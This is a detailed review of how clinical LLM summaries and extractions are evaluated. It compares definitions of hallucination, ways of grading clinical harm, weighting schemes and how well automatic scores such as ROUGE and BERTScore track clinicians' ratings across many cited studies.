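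The total is 1.8. More than half of it comes from the low haemoglobin, which could explain both her tiredness and her dizziness, whereas a simple count would have given the haemoglobin and the cheeseburgers equal weight.

The weight for the negative finding looks too low, though. The summary mentions she has been eating salty food and has some swelling in her legs, which could mean her heart failure is getting worse. Breathlessness when lying flat is a typical sign of that, so its absence is reassuring and a cardiologist would want to know. The uniqueness rule should have raised the weight if GPT-4 had listed this finding as evidence against worsening heart failure. Either GPT-4 didn't list it that way, or the published weights show only importance.

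Three doctors checked the method on 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80.0% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The agreement on importance may be too high, because the doctors saw some of GPT-4's answers before giving their own, though the paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether those answers included its importance ratings. For GPT-4's summaries, the omission scores had almost no correlation with ROUGE (0.003) or BERTScore (−0.044), so neither score would have helped identify the summaries with the worst omissions.

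Weighting missing facts by their effect on the differential diagnosis suits a first consultation, but it would work poorly for many extractions. A penicillin allergy or a recommendation to arrange a bone-density scan rarely changes the list of possible diagnoses, so Schumacher and colleagues' method could give both a weight of 0.1. For a discharge summary or a medication list, it would make more sense to weight each missing fact by whether knowing it would change what the reader does next.

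## What counts as a hallucination, and how much will clinicians tolerate?

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults, and the rate they report depends heavily on which of them they include.

### One extraction, six rates

The following note is invented.

> 67-year-old woman. Breathless on stairs for two weeks, ankles swollen, sleeps on three pillows. No chest pain. Type 2 diabetes. Stents in 2019. Takes metformin and Zestril.

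Zestril is a brand of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The note doesn't mention allergies. Suppose a model extracts ten entries, and five are plainly right: breathlessness on stairs, swollen ankles, type 2 diabetes, the stents and metformin. These are the other five:

- "sleeps on three pillows", which is in the note but not in the reference answer, because the person who prepared it overlooked this detail
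- "lisinopril", where the note has "Zestril"
- "heart failure", a reasonable inference from the symptoms that the note doesn't state
- "chest pain", which reverses the note
- "penicillin allergy", which the model made up

| Definition of hallucination | Entries it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the reference answer | three pillows, lisinopril, heart failure, chest pain, penicillin allergy | 50% |
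| Not stated outright in the source | lisinopril, heart failure, chest pain, penicillin allergy | 40% |
| Not supported by the source, with synonyms allowed | heart failure, chest pain, penicillin allergy | 30% |
| Neither supported by the source nor a reasonable inference from it | chest pain, penicillin allergy | 20% |
| Not in the source, which doesn't hold the correct value either | heart failure, penicillin allergy | 20% |
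| Invented outright | penicillin allergy | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues counted anything absent from the reference answer as a hallucination, which gave Llama 3 8B a hallucination rate of 53%. Under this definition, even correct additions count as hallucinations. People with heart failure often have to sleep propped up, so the entry saying that the patient sleeps on three pillows may be the most useful in the extraction. It counts as a hallucination only because the person who wrote the reference answer missed it. Such gaps are common. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes and found at least one material discrepancy with the consultation in every note.

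Two of the definitions give 20%, but they count different entries. If reasonable inference is acceptable, the reversed chest pain counts as a hallucination and heart failure doesn't. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) instead called a wrong statement a hallucination only if the source didn't contain the correct value. Under their rule, heart failure is a hallucination and the chest pain is an "inaccuracy".

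*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, has a sensible rule for entries like lisinopril. A model may name a drug's active ingredient even if the prescription gives only the brand, and the ingredient counts as a fabrication only if it is wrong.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses the widest definition, which also counts medically false statements. This suits a model that answers medical questions, but it is awkward for extraction. If a model faithfully copied an impossible dose from a note, the copy would count as a hallucination, even though the person who wrote the note made the mistake.

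That study also marks each response as a whole, so its rate, like case-level accuracy, can't be compared with a percentage of entries.

### GPT-4 in the emergency department

Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of 202,059 eligible adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. All the patients had gone home or to another facility rather than being admitted. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each turned the doctor's note (about 800 words) into a discharge summary, and were told not to add anything that wasn't in the note. Two emergency medicine residents independently checked ten aspects of each summary, such as allergies, examination findings and the plan. They settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a senior physician.

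| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| A hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| An omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

The team sorted the reviewers' 48 comments on GPT-4's hallucinations into types. Half were about follow-up: 11 about appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged, 7 about invented advice on when to return to the emergency department, and 6 about primary care or other instructions. Another 15 were about redacted text. The university had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and GPT-4 had filled some of the gaps with guesses, such as "headache". The remaining 9 included comments about a nitroglycerin spray the patient never received and tenderness nobody had found.

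The omissions were more varied. Reviewers most often noted missing examination findings, such as a heart murmur or a cut. In five comments, the missing finding was a pertinent negative, such as the absence of fever.

The 42% hallucination figure leaves out one of the worst-sounding errors. GPT-4 reported a patient's HINTS examination as positive when it was negative. This examination checks eye movements to help doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem in someone who is dizzy. Williams and colleagues classed the error as an inaccuracy because the correct result was in the note, but many readers would call it a hallucination.

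Williams and colleagues point out that much of the invented follow-up advice was appropriate for the patient. If redaction errors and invented instructions and return advice are not counted, the share of error-free GPT-4 summaries rises from 33% to 47%. Excluding invented advice is fair when the advice is standard, such as "return if the pain gets worse". It is harder to excuse an invented referral to rheumatology and neurology, because the patient may wait for an appointment that nobody has booked.

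The redaction errors are partly a product of the study, since doctors work from records with nothing blacked out. But they also show that GPT-4 filled gaps by guessing. In one serious error, it gave a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Research datasets often have such gaps. In the hospital records Schwethelm and colleagues used, for example, redaction had removed some clinical terms along with the names.

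Gaps occur in ordinary care too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products that draft notes. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and one product recorded an aspirin allergy. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

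### Later rates

The 42% hallucination rate that Williams and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest, because they used the June 2023 version. More recent rates look much lower, but some of the difference comes from using a different unit of measurement.

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 clinicians in Flanders checked GPT-4o's summaries of 30 Dutch discharge letters, which a physician had adapted from real ones. The clinicians answered 33 questions about the content of each summary and reported a hallucination in 3.1% of their answers, or about one per summary for the average reviewer. If the hallucinations were spread at random, roughly 65% of the summaries would contain at least one, so the 3.1% rate doesn't show that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4.

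The hallucination rate was highest for medication, at 7.8%. Most of these hallucinations were about whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, rather than the drug itself. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not among the discharge medicines, and GPT-4o marked it "unchanged". Some reviewers called this a hallucination and others didn't. Agreement on hallucinations was low overall (a kappa of 0.235), even though all the reviewers had the same definition, "information not present in the original clinical text".

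*One note in three* cites two other rates. In one study, 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from model-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. At that rate, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing a hallucination. A company that sells note-drafting software found hallucinations in 31% of its product's notes, but also in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. Either physicians often invent details, or the definition of a hallucination included details that they legitimately add.

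The reviewer's instructions can greatly change how many errors are confirmed. Fox and colleagues gave a model 1,295 possible errors of all kinds, not just hallucinations, from 115 of the notes in their study. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians also reviewed 13 possible errors that the stricter procedure had rated important but still rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. The sample is small, but it suggests that clinicians count more errors than a model following the stricter instruction does.

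### Should clinical inference count?

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the documentation company Augnito, proposes counting a statement as a hallucination only if it contradicts the conversation or has no basis in it. Direct statements, paraphrases, brand names and reasonable clinical inferences would be acceptable, but a specific drug, dose or duration would always need an equivalent in the source.

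In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), resident physicians rated GPT-4o's summaries of 31 phone calls about suspected heart attacks. A hallucination was defined as anything the residents couldn't verify in the recording. In one call the doctors mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the model added hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver failure. The residents marked such inferences as hallucinations without calling them wrong. A hospital that chose its software by this count might end up with the product least likely to draw an obvious conclusion.

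Still, Augnito's evidence is weaker than the fall from 35% to 9% suggests, because the new instructions also allowed synonyms and brand names. In the paper's worked example, the strict model judge flagged ten statements that the lenient one accepted. Only five were inferences. The rest were rewordings such as "emesis" for "vomiting", which hardly anyone would call hallucinations. The human annotators' average was close to the lenient judge's, but they could have flagged different statements.

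The sample note in the paper shows how easily an inference can go too far. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note has "15 pack-year history". Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking, and nobody had asked how much he smoked. At two packs a day the figure would be 30, which could affect whether he is offered lung cancer screening. The note also gives his age as 54, which is not in the transcript. The lenient judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress", citing normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

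Augnito argues that the lenient instructions still catch genuine fabrications. It gives two examples, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which appears in the sample note. Augnito has a commercial interest in the result, since the new definition makes documentation software look about four times as accurate.

Another reason for caution is that later readers may rely on an inference without knowing where it came from. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had a model insert a possible diagnosis that the record didn't mention into a patient's notes. A second model then summarised the hospital stay. The planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries if it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it does not. It nearly always reappeared as a possibility rather than a fact, and the usual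 quality scores didn't detect it.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of these cases and judged the planted diagnosis unsupported in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reappeared, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Augnito could argue that its definition counts these as hallucinations, because they were planted rather than reasonably inferred. But that definition depends on separating inference from fabrication, which is evidently hard, since the clinician accepted 10 of the 24 diagnoses even though the team had deliberately chosen ones that were absent from the record.

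Wrenn and colleagues suggest rating fabrication and valid inference separately, which seems better than either counting every inference as a hallucination or exempting them all. An extraction's schema can help by separating inferences from recorded diagnoses. Listing "Heart failure" under "Conditions" is misleading because a reader will assume that a doctor diagnosed it. A doctor can accept or ignore it if it appears under "Possible diagnoses suggested by the model", next to the breathlessness, the swollen ankles and the use of three pillows.

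### What tolerance means

"Hallucination tolerance" can mean the number of unsupported statements a reviewer will accept, or how usable an extraction remains despite them. It isn't clear which the physicians in CaseReportBench were rating.

An extraction with one unsupported entry can do more harm than an extraction with several. Suppose a hospital accepts at most one unsupported entry per extraction. An extraction with three invented appointment dates fails, though a doctor could delete the dates in seconds and use the rest. An extraction whose only fault is an invented penicillin allergy passes, and the patient may get worse antibiotics for years.

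Reviewers found the summaries of heart attack calls useful despite their hallucinations. On average, they rated the summaries 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.4 for being free of hallucination, which was one of the two lowest ratings. However, the reviewers agreed only slightly with each other, and many of the statements they marked as hallucinations were valid inferences.

Tolerance should depend first on which field is wrong. The invented aspirin allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Calling a patient's stents "coronary" when the source gives no location, as happened in Schwethelm and colleagues' data, is a smaller fault. Most stents are coronary, so the guess is often right, and many readers would do nothing differently. It would matter more to a researcher counting patients with coronary disease. *RxScribe Bench* counts invented drugs, invented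 clinical values and invented administrative details separately, so that a wrong clinic address can't obscure a made-up medicine.

How easily a reader can spot the error also matters. A patient called Gemzar is absurd, and so is a temperature of 13.7°C, which one of the products in Fox and colleagues' study recorded. Plausible inventions are more dangerous. Two of the products wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. The doctor who made the call would notice the error if they read the note carefully, but the next doctor would have no reason to doubt it.

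Some errors are easy to check when a summary links to its source. On several of the heart attack calls, a doctor had a drug ready or was considering it, and the summary listed it as given. A quotation from the call, which Wrenn and colleagues recommend including, would let the reader see the mistake at once. Their argument also applies to inferences. The receiving doctor can disagree with a summary that calls a patient stable if it includes the blood pressure, but has nothing to check the claim against if the summary only lists a drug as given.

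The allergy field is a good place to require a link to the passage where someone recorded the answer. "No known allergies" looks routine, so few readers would question it, but an invented entry could be fatal. If there is no such passage, the schema can fill the field with "not documented".

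## How is the clinical harm of an error graded?

A clinician grades an error by judging what could happen to the patient if nobody corrected it. The simplest scales have two grades, usually separated by whether the error would change what a doctor does.

Researchers define a serious error differently. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, tested a system that answers questions from the records of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They called an error clinically significant if they expected that a doctor relying on it would manage the patient differently. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied notes that GPT-4 drafted from consultations. They called an error major if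 it could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

The difference between "would" and "could" affects the count. Suppose an extraction for a patient with a sprained ankle omits a penicillin allergy. The doctor will treat the ankle the same way, so the omission is probably insignificant by the first definition. But it could lead to a dangerous prescription next month, so it is arguably major by the second.

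Fox and colleagues settle such cases with a written procedure for errors in drafted notes. The grader goes through these questions in order:

1. Would a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, for example by concealing an allergy? If so, it is also critical.
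3. Does it materially weaken the note as a clinical record? If so, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

The missing allergy is graded critical at the second question, not the first. In the chest-pain extraction, the missing 13:00 troponin test is critical at the first question, while the missing denial of fainting is probably supporting. A grader who can't decide between two grades has to choose the lower one. This prevents grades from creeping upwards, but makes an undercount of critical errors more likely than an overcount.

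Longer scales distinguish degrees of injury. For the emergency department summaries, Williams and colleagues adapted a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It runs from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (death), with 1 for distress or inconvenience, 3 for temporary harm and 4 for permanent harm. One senior physician graded all of GPT-4's errors, and the average score was 0.57.

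Three errors got a 4 or more. The invented stroke diagnosis got a 6, and two omissions got a 4. One summary didn't mention that staff had triggered the hospital's emergency response for a stroke, and another left out a measurement of the patient's eye pressure. An average of 0.57 doesn't show that any errors were this serious. It also treats the grades as quantities, so seven errors that cause inconvenience count as much as one that could kill.

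### Combining severity with likelihood

A very serious consequence may also be very unlikely, so safety assessments often combine severity with likelihood. The risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* does this, with the consequence across the top.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
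| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk rated 1 needs no action. A 2 is tolerable if reducing it further would not be worthwhile, and a 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. A 4 or 5 is unacceptable.

The matrix's labels are easy to misread. "Major" includes the death of one patient, and "significant" includes a slow-healing minor injury to one patient. Asgari and colleagues used the same matrix, but they called any error "major" if it could change a diagnosis or a patient's care, and most such changes are far less serious than a death.

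They graded likelihood by how often an error occurred, with less than 1% counting as very low and 10–60% as medium. Each of their experiments had only 25 notes, which is too few to measure rates at the lower end of that scale. One error in 25 notes is 4%, and even with no errors, the true rate could be as high as 11%, which would count as medium.

The likelihood rating measures how likely the error is to occur, not how likely it is to cause harm. A mistake that appears in every note would be rated "very high" even if every reader noticed it and it therefore rarely hurt anyone.

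O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) graded errors in transcripts of dictated surgical cases in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*. They counted an error as clinically significant only if it changed the meaning in a way that wasn't immediately obvious. For example, one system wrote 75 mg of aspirin instead of 300 mg. Doctors prescribe both doses, for different purposes, so a reader could easily miss the mistake.

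### How weights can reverse a ranking

To compare systems by harm, researchers often give each grade of error a weight and add up the weights. Suppose two systems each extract 1,000 facts and get 50 wrong, so both are 95% accurate. The last two columns show each system's total harm under two sets of weights for minor, moderate and severe errors.

| | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 10, 100 |
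|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 230 |
| System B | 45 | 2 | 3 | 61 | 365 |

With the first set of weights, System A's total is 30 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 70 and System B's is 45 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 61, so System B scores better. With the second set, System B's three severe errors add 300 points, so System A scores better. A third system with 60 minor errors and no others would be less accurate than either, at 94%, but would have the lowest total with both sets.

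One severe error counts as much as four minor ones under the first set of weights, and as much as a hundred under the second. Which set is right can't be calculated. A doctor who has to correct minor errors all day might prefer the first, while a patient might prefer the second.

The researchers who design a score usually choose its weights. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how well models decide which patients in Nigerian primary care need urgent referral, weights its three levels of urgency 1, 2 and 4, from least to most urgent. This seems reasonable, but it also rewards excessive caution. If the three levels were equally common, a program that referred everyone immediately would be right for 33% of patients but score 4 ÷ 7, or 57%.

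Other teams disagree about which kind of error is worst. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests models that check cancer treatment recommendations, gives its highest weight to approving a therapy that the evidence doesn't support. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026), on ultrasound reports, gives omissions a weight of 0.40, incorrect statements 0.35 and unsupported additions 0.25. Because the tasks are different, the weights don't have to match, but each set needs a justification.

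The *OpenMTB-Audit* team raised and lowered each weight by 0.05 and found that the ranking of systems stayed the same. This doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under a larger change, such as doubling one weight. *Beyond Report Imitation* describes its combined score as a proxy, "not a clinical utility function", and also reports the three parts separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

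Another option is to report severity alongside accuracy, without using weights to merge them. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) took this approach. Clinicians graded how harmful each wrong answer to a set of radiology questions would be, without knowing how many models had chosen it.

A hospital may also assess the risks itself. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, an organisation that adopts note-drafting software appoints a Clinical Safety Officer and keeps a hazard log.

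O'Kane and colleagues' results show that a ranking of real systems can reverse when only clinically significant errors are counted, even without weights. One person read 100 published surgical case reports aloud, and eight systems transcribed the recordings. Heidi-Health, a commercial product, made 1,528 errors, and OpenAI's Whisper made 3,337. But 89 of Heidi-Health's errors were clinically significant, compared with 77 of Whisper's. The difference between 89 and 77 could easily be chance, but Heidi-Health clearly wasn't twice as safe as Whisper, even though it made less than half as many errors.

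The reviewers judged that 53 of the 849 clinically significant errors across all eight systems (about 6%) could lead to serious deterioration or death. Of those 53, 21 involved the type or dose of a drug.

### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Moll and colleagues compared the severity of a model's errors with the severity of disagreements between doctors. Their system, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, searches a patient's documents and laboratory results in several steps before it answers. Patients with myeloma are often treated for years, and the 811 in the study had 44,962 documents in total.

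The team sampled 100 patients and assigned five questions to each. Some questions could be answered from one document, such as whether the patient was currently taking a certain drug. Others required piecing together a treatment history or deciding whether the patient met the criteria for a therapy. Two oncologists from a group of four independently answered each question using the patient's record, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. This produced reference answers for 469 patient-question pairs.

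The system's answer differed from the reference answer in 115 pairs. The senior haematologist sorted them into six categories.

| Category | Single lookup (200 pairs) | History over time (179 pairs) | Criteria (90 pairs) | All (469 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 14 | 12 | 7 | 33 |
| Clinically insignificant error | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
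| Acceptable or ambiguous | 9 | 12 | 18 | 39 |
| Error in the reference answer | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| No valid output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 46 | 36 | 115 |

In 50 of the 115 mismatched pairs, the system's answer was defensible or better than the reference answer, so the count of mismatches greatly overstates the number of errors. Significant and insignificant errors total 57, or 12.2% of all pairs.

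The oncologists had disagreed with each other at nearly the same rate. They disagreed on 64 pairs (13.6%), not counting differences in wording and other harmless variation. By these rates alone, the system was about as reliable as a specialist.

That conclusion changes when severity is considered. About 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 18.8% of the oncologists' disagreements. These clinically significant cases made up 7.0% of all pairs for the system and 2.6% for the oncologists.

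The true gap may be wider, because a disagreement involves two oncologists and often only one of them is wrong. If only one was wrong in each of the 12 significant disagreements, each oncologist made a significant error in about 1.3% of pairs on average, not counting errors that both made. On the other hand, Moll and colleagues graded a run in which the system agreed with the reference answers 77.8% of the time, slightly below its average of 80.1%, so its usual rate of significant errors may be a little under 7.0%.

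The table also shows that harder questions weren't much more dangerous. The share of pairs with a mismatch rose from 16.5% for single lookups to 40% for questions about criteria, but the share with a significant error stayed between 6.7% and 7.8%. Half of the mismatches on criteria were acceptable or ambiguous, whereas a wrong answer to a simple question about a current drug is seldom harmless. The numbers in each group are small, but someone who looked only at agreement would probably have checked mostly the hardest questions.

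These results depend on one person's grading. The senior haematologist who graded the errors had also written the questions and settled the disagreements, and knew the source of each error. As a check, one of the four oncologists regraded 46 of the 115 mismatches without seeing the original grades. Agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.667 for the six categories and 0.802 when the team merged them into three levels of severity, though the second grader had also helped to make the reference answers.

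*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, found a similar pattern. Average harm scores were low for models and physicians, but eight of DeepSeek's records (3.1%) and five of ChatGPT's (2.0%) had a high potential for harm, compared with two of the physicians' (0.8%). This is weak support because the counts are so small. The paper reports a p-value of 0.02, but an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives about 0.16.

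### What happens to the answers marked correct?

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) graded the errors found by automatic scoring. Models answered up to 21 fixed questions about each of 183 patients' records, such as which breast had the tumour and whether the cancer had spread. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer and none of the wrong options. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, got 95.3% of 1,664 answers right.

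An oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers that the program had marked wrong.

| Oncologist's judgement | Answers | Share of all 1,664 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 0.9% |
| Clinically insignificant error | 15 | 0.9% |
| Clinically significant error | 48 | 2.9% |

The program counted 78 errors, over 60% more than the number that were clinically significant. But three-quarters of the 63 real errors were significant, a larger share than in the myeloma study, probably because the Finnish questions were all about facts that help determine treatment. An extraction that also covered less important facts would have a smaller share of significant errors, even if the model were no safer.

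The figure of 2.9% is probably too low, because the oncologist saw few of the 1,586 answers that the program had marked correct. Those few came from a second check. The team had asked every question in two wordings, and the oncologist reviewed 38 pairs of answers in which the program had marked one correct and the other wrong. In 16 of these pairs, one answer was correct and the other contained a clinically significant error.

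Nobody rechecked an answer if the program had passed both wordings. If the reference answer was wrong and the model made the same mistake, the error went undetected. If 1% of the answers marked correct contained a significant error, that would add 16 to the 48 and raise the rate from 2.9% to nearly 4%. Grading a random sample of the passed answers would have given a real estimate.

The choice of questions may also have lowered the figure. The same oncologist had made the reference answers, labelling everything twice, two months apart. The team dropped the 242 of 1,927 answers that changed between rounds. This made the reference answers more consistent, but it also removed cases that were hard even for a specialist, and models probably make more mistakes on those too.

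### Are hallucinations worse than omissions?

The 1.47% hallucination rate for sentences in model-written notes comes from a study by Asgari and colleagues. They ran 18 experiments, most with different instructions to GPT-4, and each experiment produced 25 notes from consultation transcripts. Two of 50 doctors checked each note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician resolved their disagreements.

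| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors as a share of sentences checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues' conclusion that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm is true of a single error, since a hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. But doctors read whole notes, and the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes, so dividing omissions by transcript sentences and hallucinations by note sentences hides this difference.

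Williams and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4's average omission was more harmful than its average hallucination, scoring 0.67 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7. The results probably differ because many of GPT-4's hallucinations were sensible but invented advice about follow-up, whereas 30% of the hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' study reversed a fact. Neither type of error is always worse, because the average harm of each depends on what the model invents or leaves out.

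The pooled rates also average very different set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. That experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, including 25 of the 84 major ones. Another experiment asked for structured output under fixed headings, and its 25 notes contained two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

The second result is encouraging for extraction, but the team improved its instructions over several rounds of testing on the same small set of consultations, so new consultations might give worse results. Every author worked for Tortus AI, which sells note-drafting software, so an independent test would be especially useful.

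### Potential harm and observed harm

None of these studies observed an error harming a patient. Williams and colleagues adapted a scale for incidents that have already happened to grade what might happen. O'Kane and colleagues asked reviewers to assume that nobody corrected the error and that someone acted on it.

Those assumptions leave out most of what determines whether a patient is harmed. Suppose 1,000 extractions omit a penicillin allergy. Doctors prescribe penicillin to 50 of these patients, and a pharmacist or the patient catches the mistake in 40 cases. Of the 10 patients who take the drug, one has a serious reaction. A grader who considers the worst case will give all 1,000 omissions the highest grade, while one who considers the usual case will give them the lowest. Grading instructions should specify which case to consider.

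Grades of potential harm can also be too low. A grader who has one reader in mind may not foresee that another doctor will copy the error into a referral, or that a researcher will use the same field to select patients for a trial.

Grading harm is difficult even when the outcome is known. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) asked nurses to rate the harm patients had experienced, based on descriptions of incidents such as medication errors. The nurses used the US agency's definitions, yet their agreement was relatively poor. A simpler judgement may be more reliable. O'Kane and colleagues' reviewers agreed on whether an error was clinically significant with a kappa of 0.92.

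Only a study that follows patients can show how much harm the errors do, and it would have to be large. If 7% of answers contained a significant error and one in a hundred of those errors injured someone, about one in every 1,400 answers that doctors used would lead to an injury.

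## How closely do automatic scores follow clinicians' judgements?

A study at a New York hospital found that automatic scores and physicians' ratings ranked a model's notes and doctors' notes in opposite orders. The hospital's emergency doctors write a handoff note for the ward team whenever they admit a patient. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained Llama 2, a small and now long outdated model, to write the narrative parts of these notes. Fixed rules filled in the test results, vital signs and medications. The team scored the model's notes and the doctors' own notes automatically, and three emergency physicians rated both versions for 50 patients.

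| Measure (higher is better) | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| SCALE (support in the source notes) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness (1–5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

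The model's notes scored better than the doctors' notes on every automatic measure, but reviewers rated them worse on every criterion. Most of the model's notes were still usable, and the reviewers found no life-threatening errors in either set. But they gave the model's notes a 2 for safety in 11 of 150 ratings, and gave the doctors' notes a 2 in only one.

The choice of reference answers explains much of this. The original handoff notes varied in quality, so the team spent about 200 hours editing them. The model learned from 1,500 edited notes, and the team then scored it against more notes edited in the same way. The doctors had written tersely, with shortcuts and jargon, and their ROUGE-2 was 0.088 mostly because they didn't write in the edited style.

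SCALE needs no reference answer, because it checks whether the source notes support each statement. It still scored the model higher than the doctors. Hartman and colleagues point out that doctors often add knowledge that is not in the source notes, which lowers their SCALE scores.

The ratings also have a weakness, because the three reviewers had helped to edit the training notes. But this should have made them favour the model, which makes their preference for the doctors' notes more convincing.

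### How to measure the relation

The handoff study compared averages for two groups of notes, so it can't show whether the model's higher-scoring notes were better than its lower-scoring ones. To find that out, researchers calculate a correlation. Here are five invented extractions.

| Extraction | Automatic score | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 3 |
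| D | 0.60 | 2 |
| E | 0.50 | 4 |

Kendall's tau compares every possible pair of the five extractions. In eight of the ten pairs, the extraction with the higher score has fewer errors, and in two it has more. Tau is therefore (2 − 8) ÷ 10 = −0.6. The negative sign is good here, because a high score should go with few errors. Spearman's rho compares the ranks, and for the same extractions it is −0.8. A tau from one study is therefore not comparable with a rho from another.

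Neither correlation measures how good the extractions are, since both would stay the same if every extraction had ten more errors. They also don't measure how serious an error is. If A's one error was a missing insulin entry, A might be the most dangerous of the five extractions despite its high score.

Differences between the records can also produce a correlation. Suppose half of a set of extractions come from short clinic notes and half from long hospital stays. Short notes are easier to match and have fewer details to get wrong, so a score could correlate well with errors across the whole set and still be useless for choosing between two extractions of the same note.

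The other method is to plant changes in a text, some dangerous and some harmless, and measure how much each one lowers the score. This shows directly which changes affect the score, although planted errors may differ from the ones models make.

### Dangerous and harmless changes

*ReEvalMed*, the chest X-ray test in which BERTScore did badly on negation, also tested many other kinds of change. Li and colleagues created 400 pairs of reports, half with a clinically significant change and half with a harmless one. For example, one significant change turned a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm mass, while a harmless one described a breathing tube as 0.9 cm from a landmark instead of within 1 cm.

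A good score would be low in the first column below and high in the second.

| Score (0–100) | Significant changes | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| RadGraph | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

RadGraph turns each report into a network of findings and body parts and compares the networks. GREEN uses a language model to find and explain errors. Of the nine scores that Li and colleagues tested, only CheXbert and GREEN were higher for harmless changes than for significant ones, and the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

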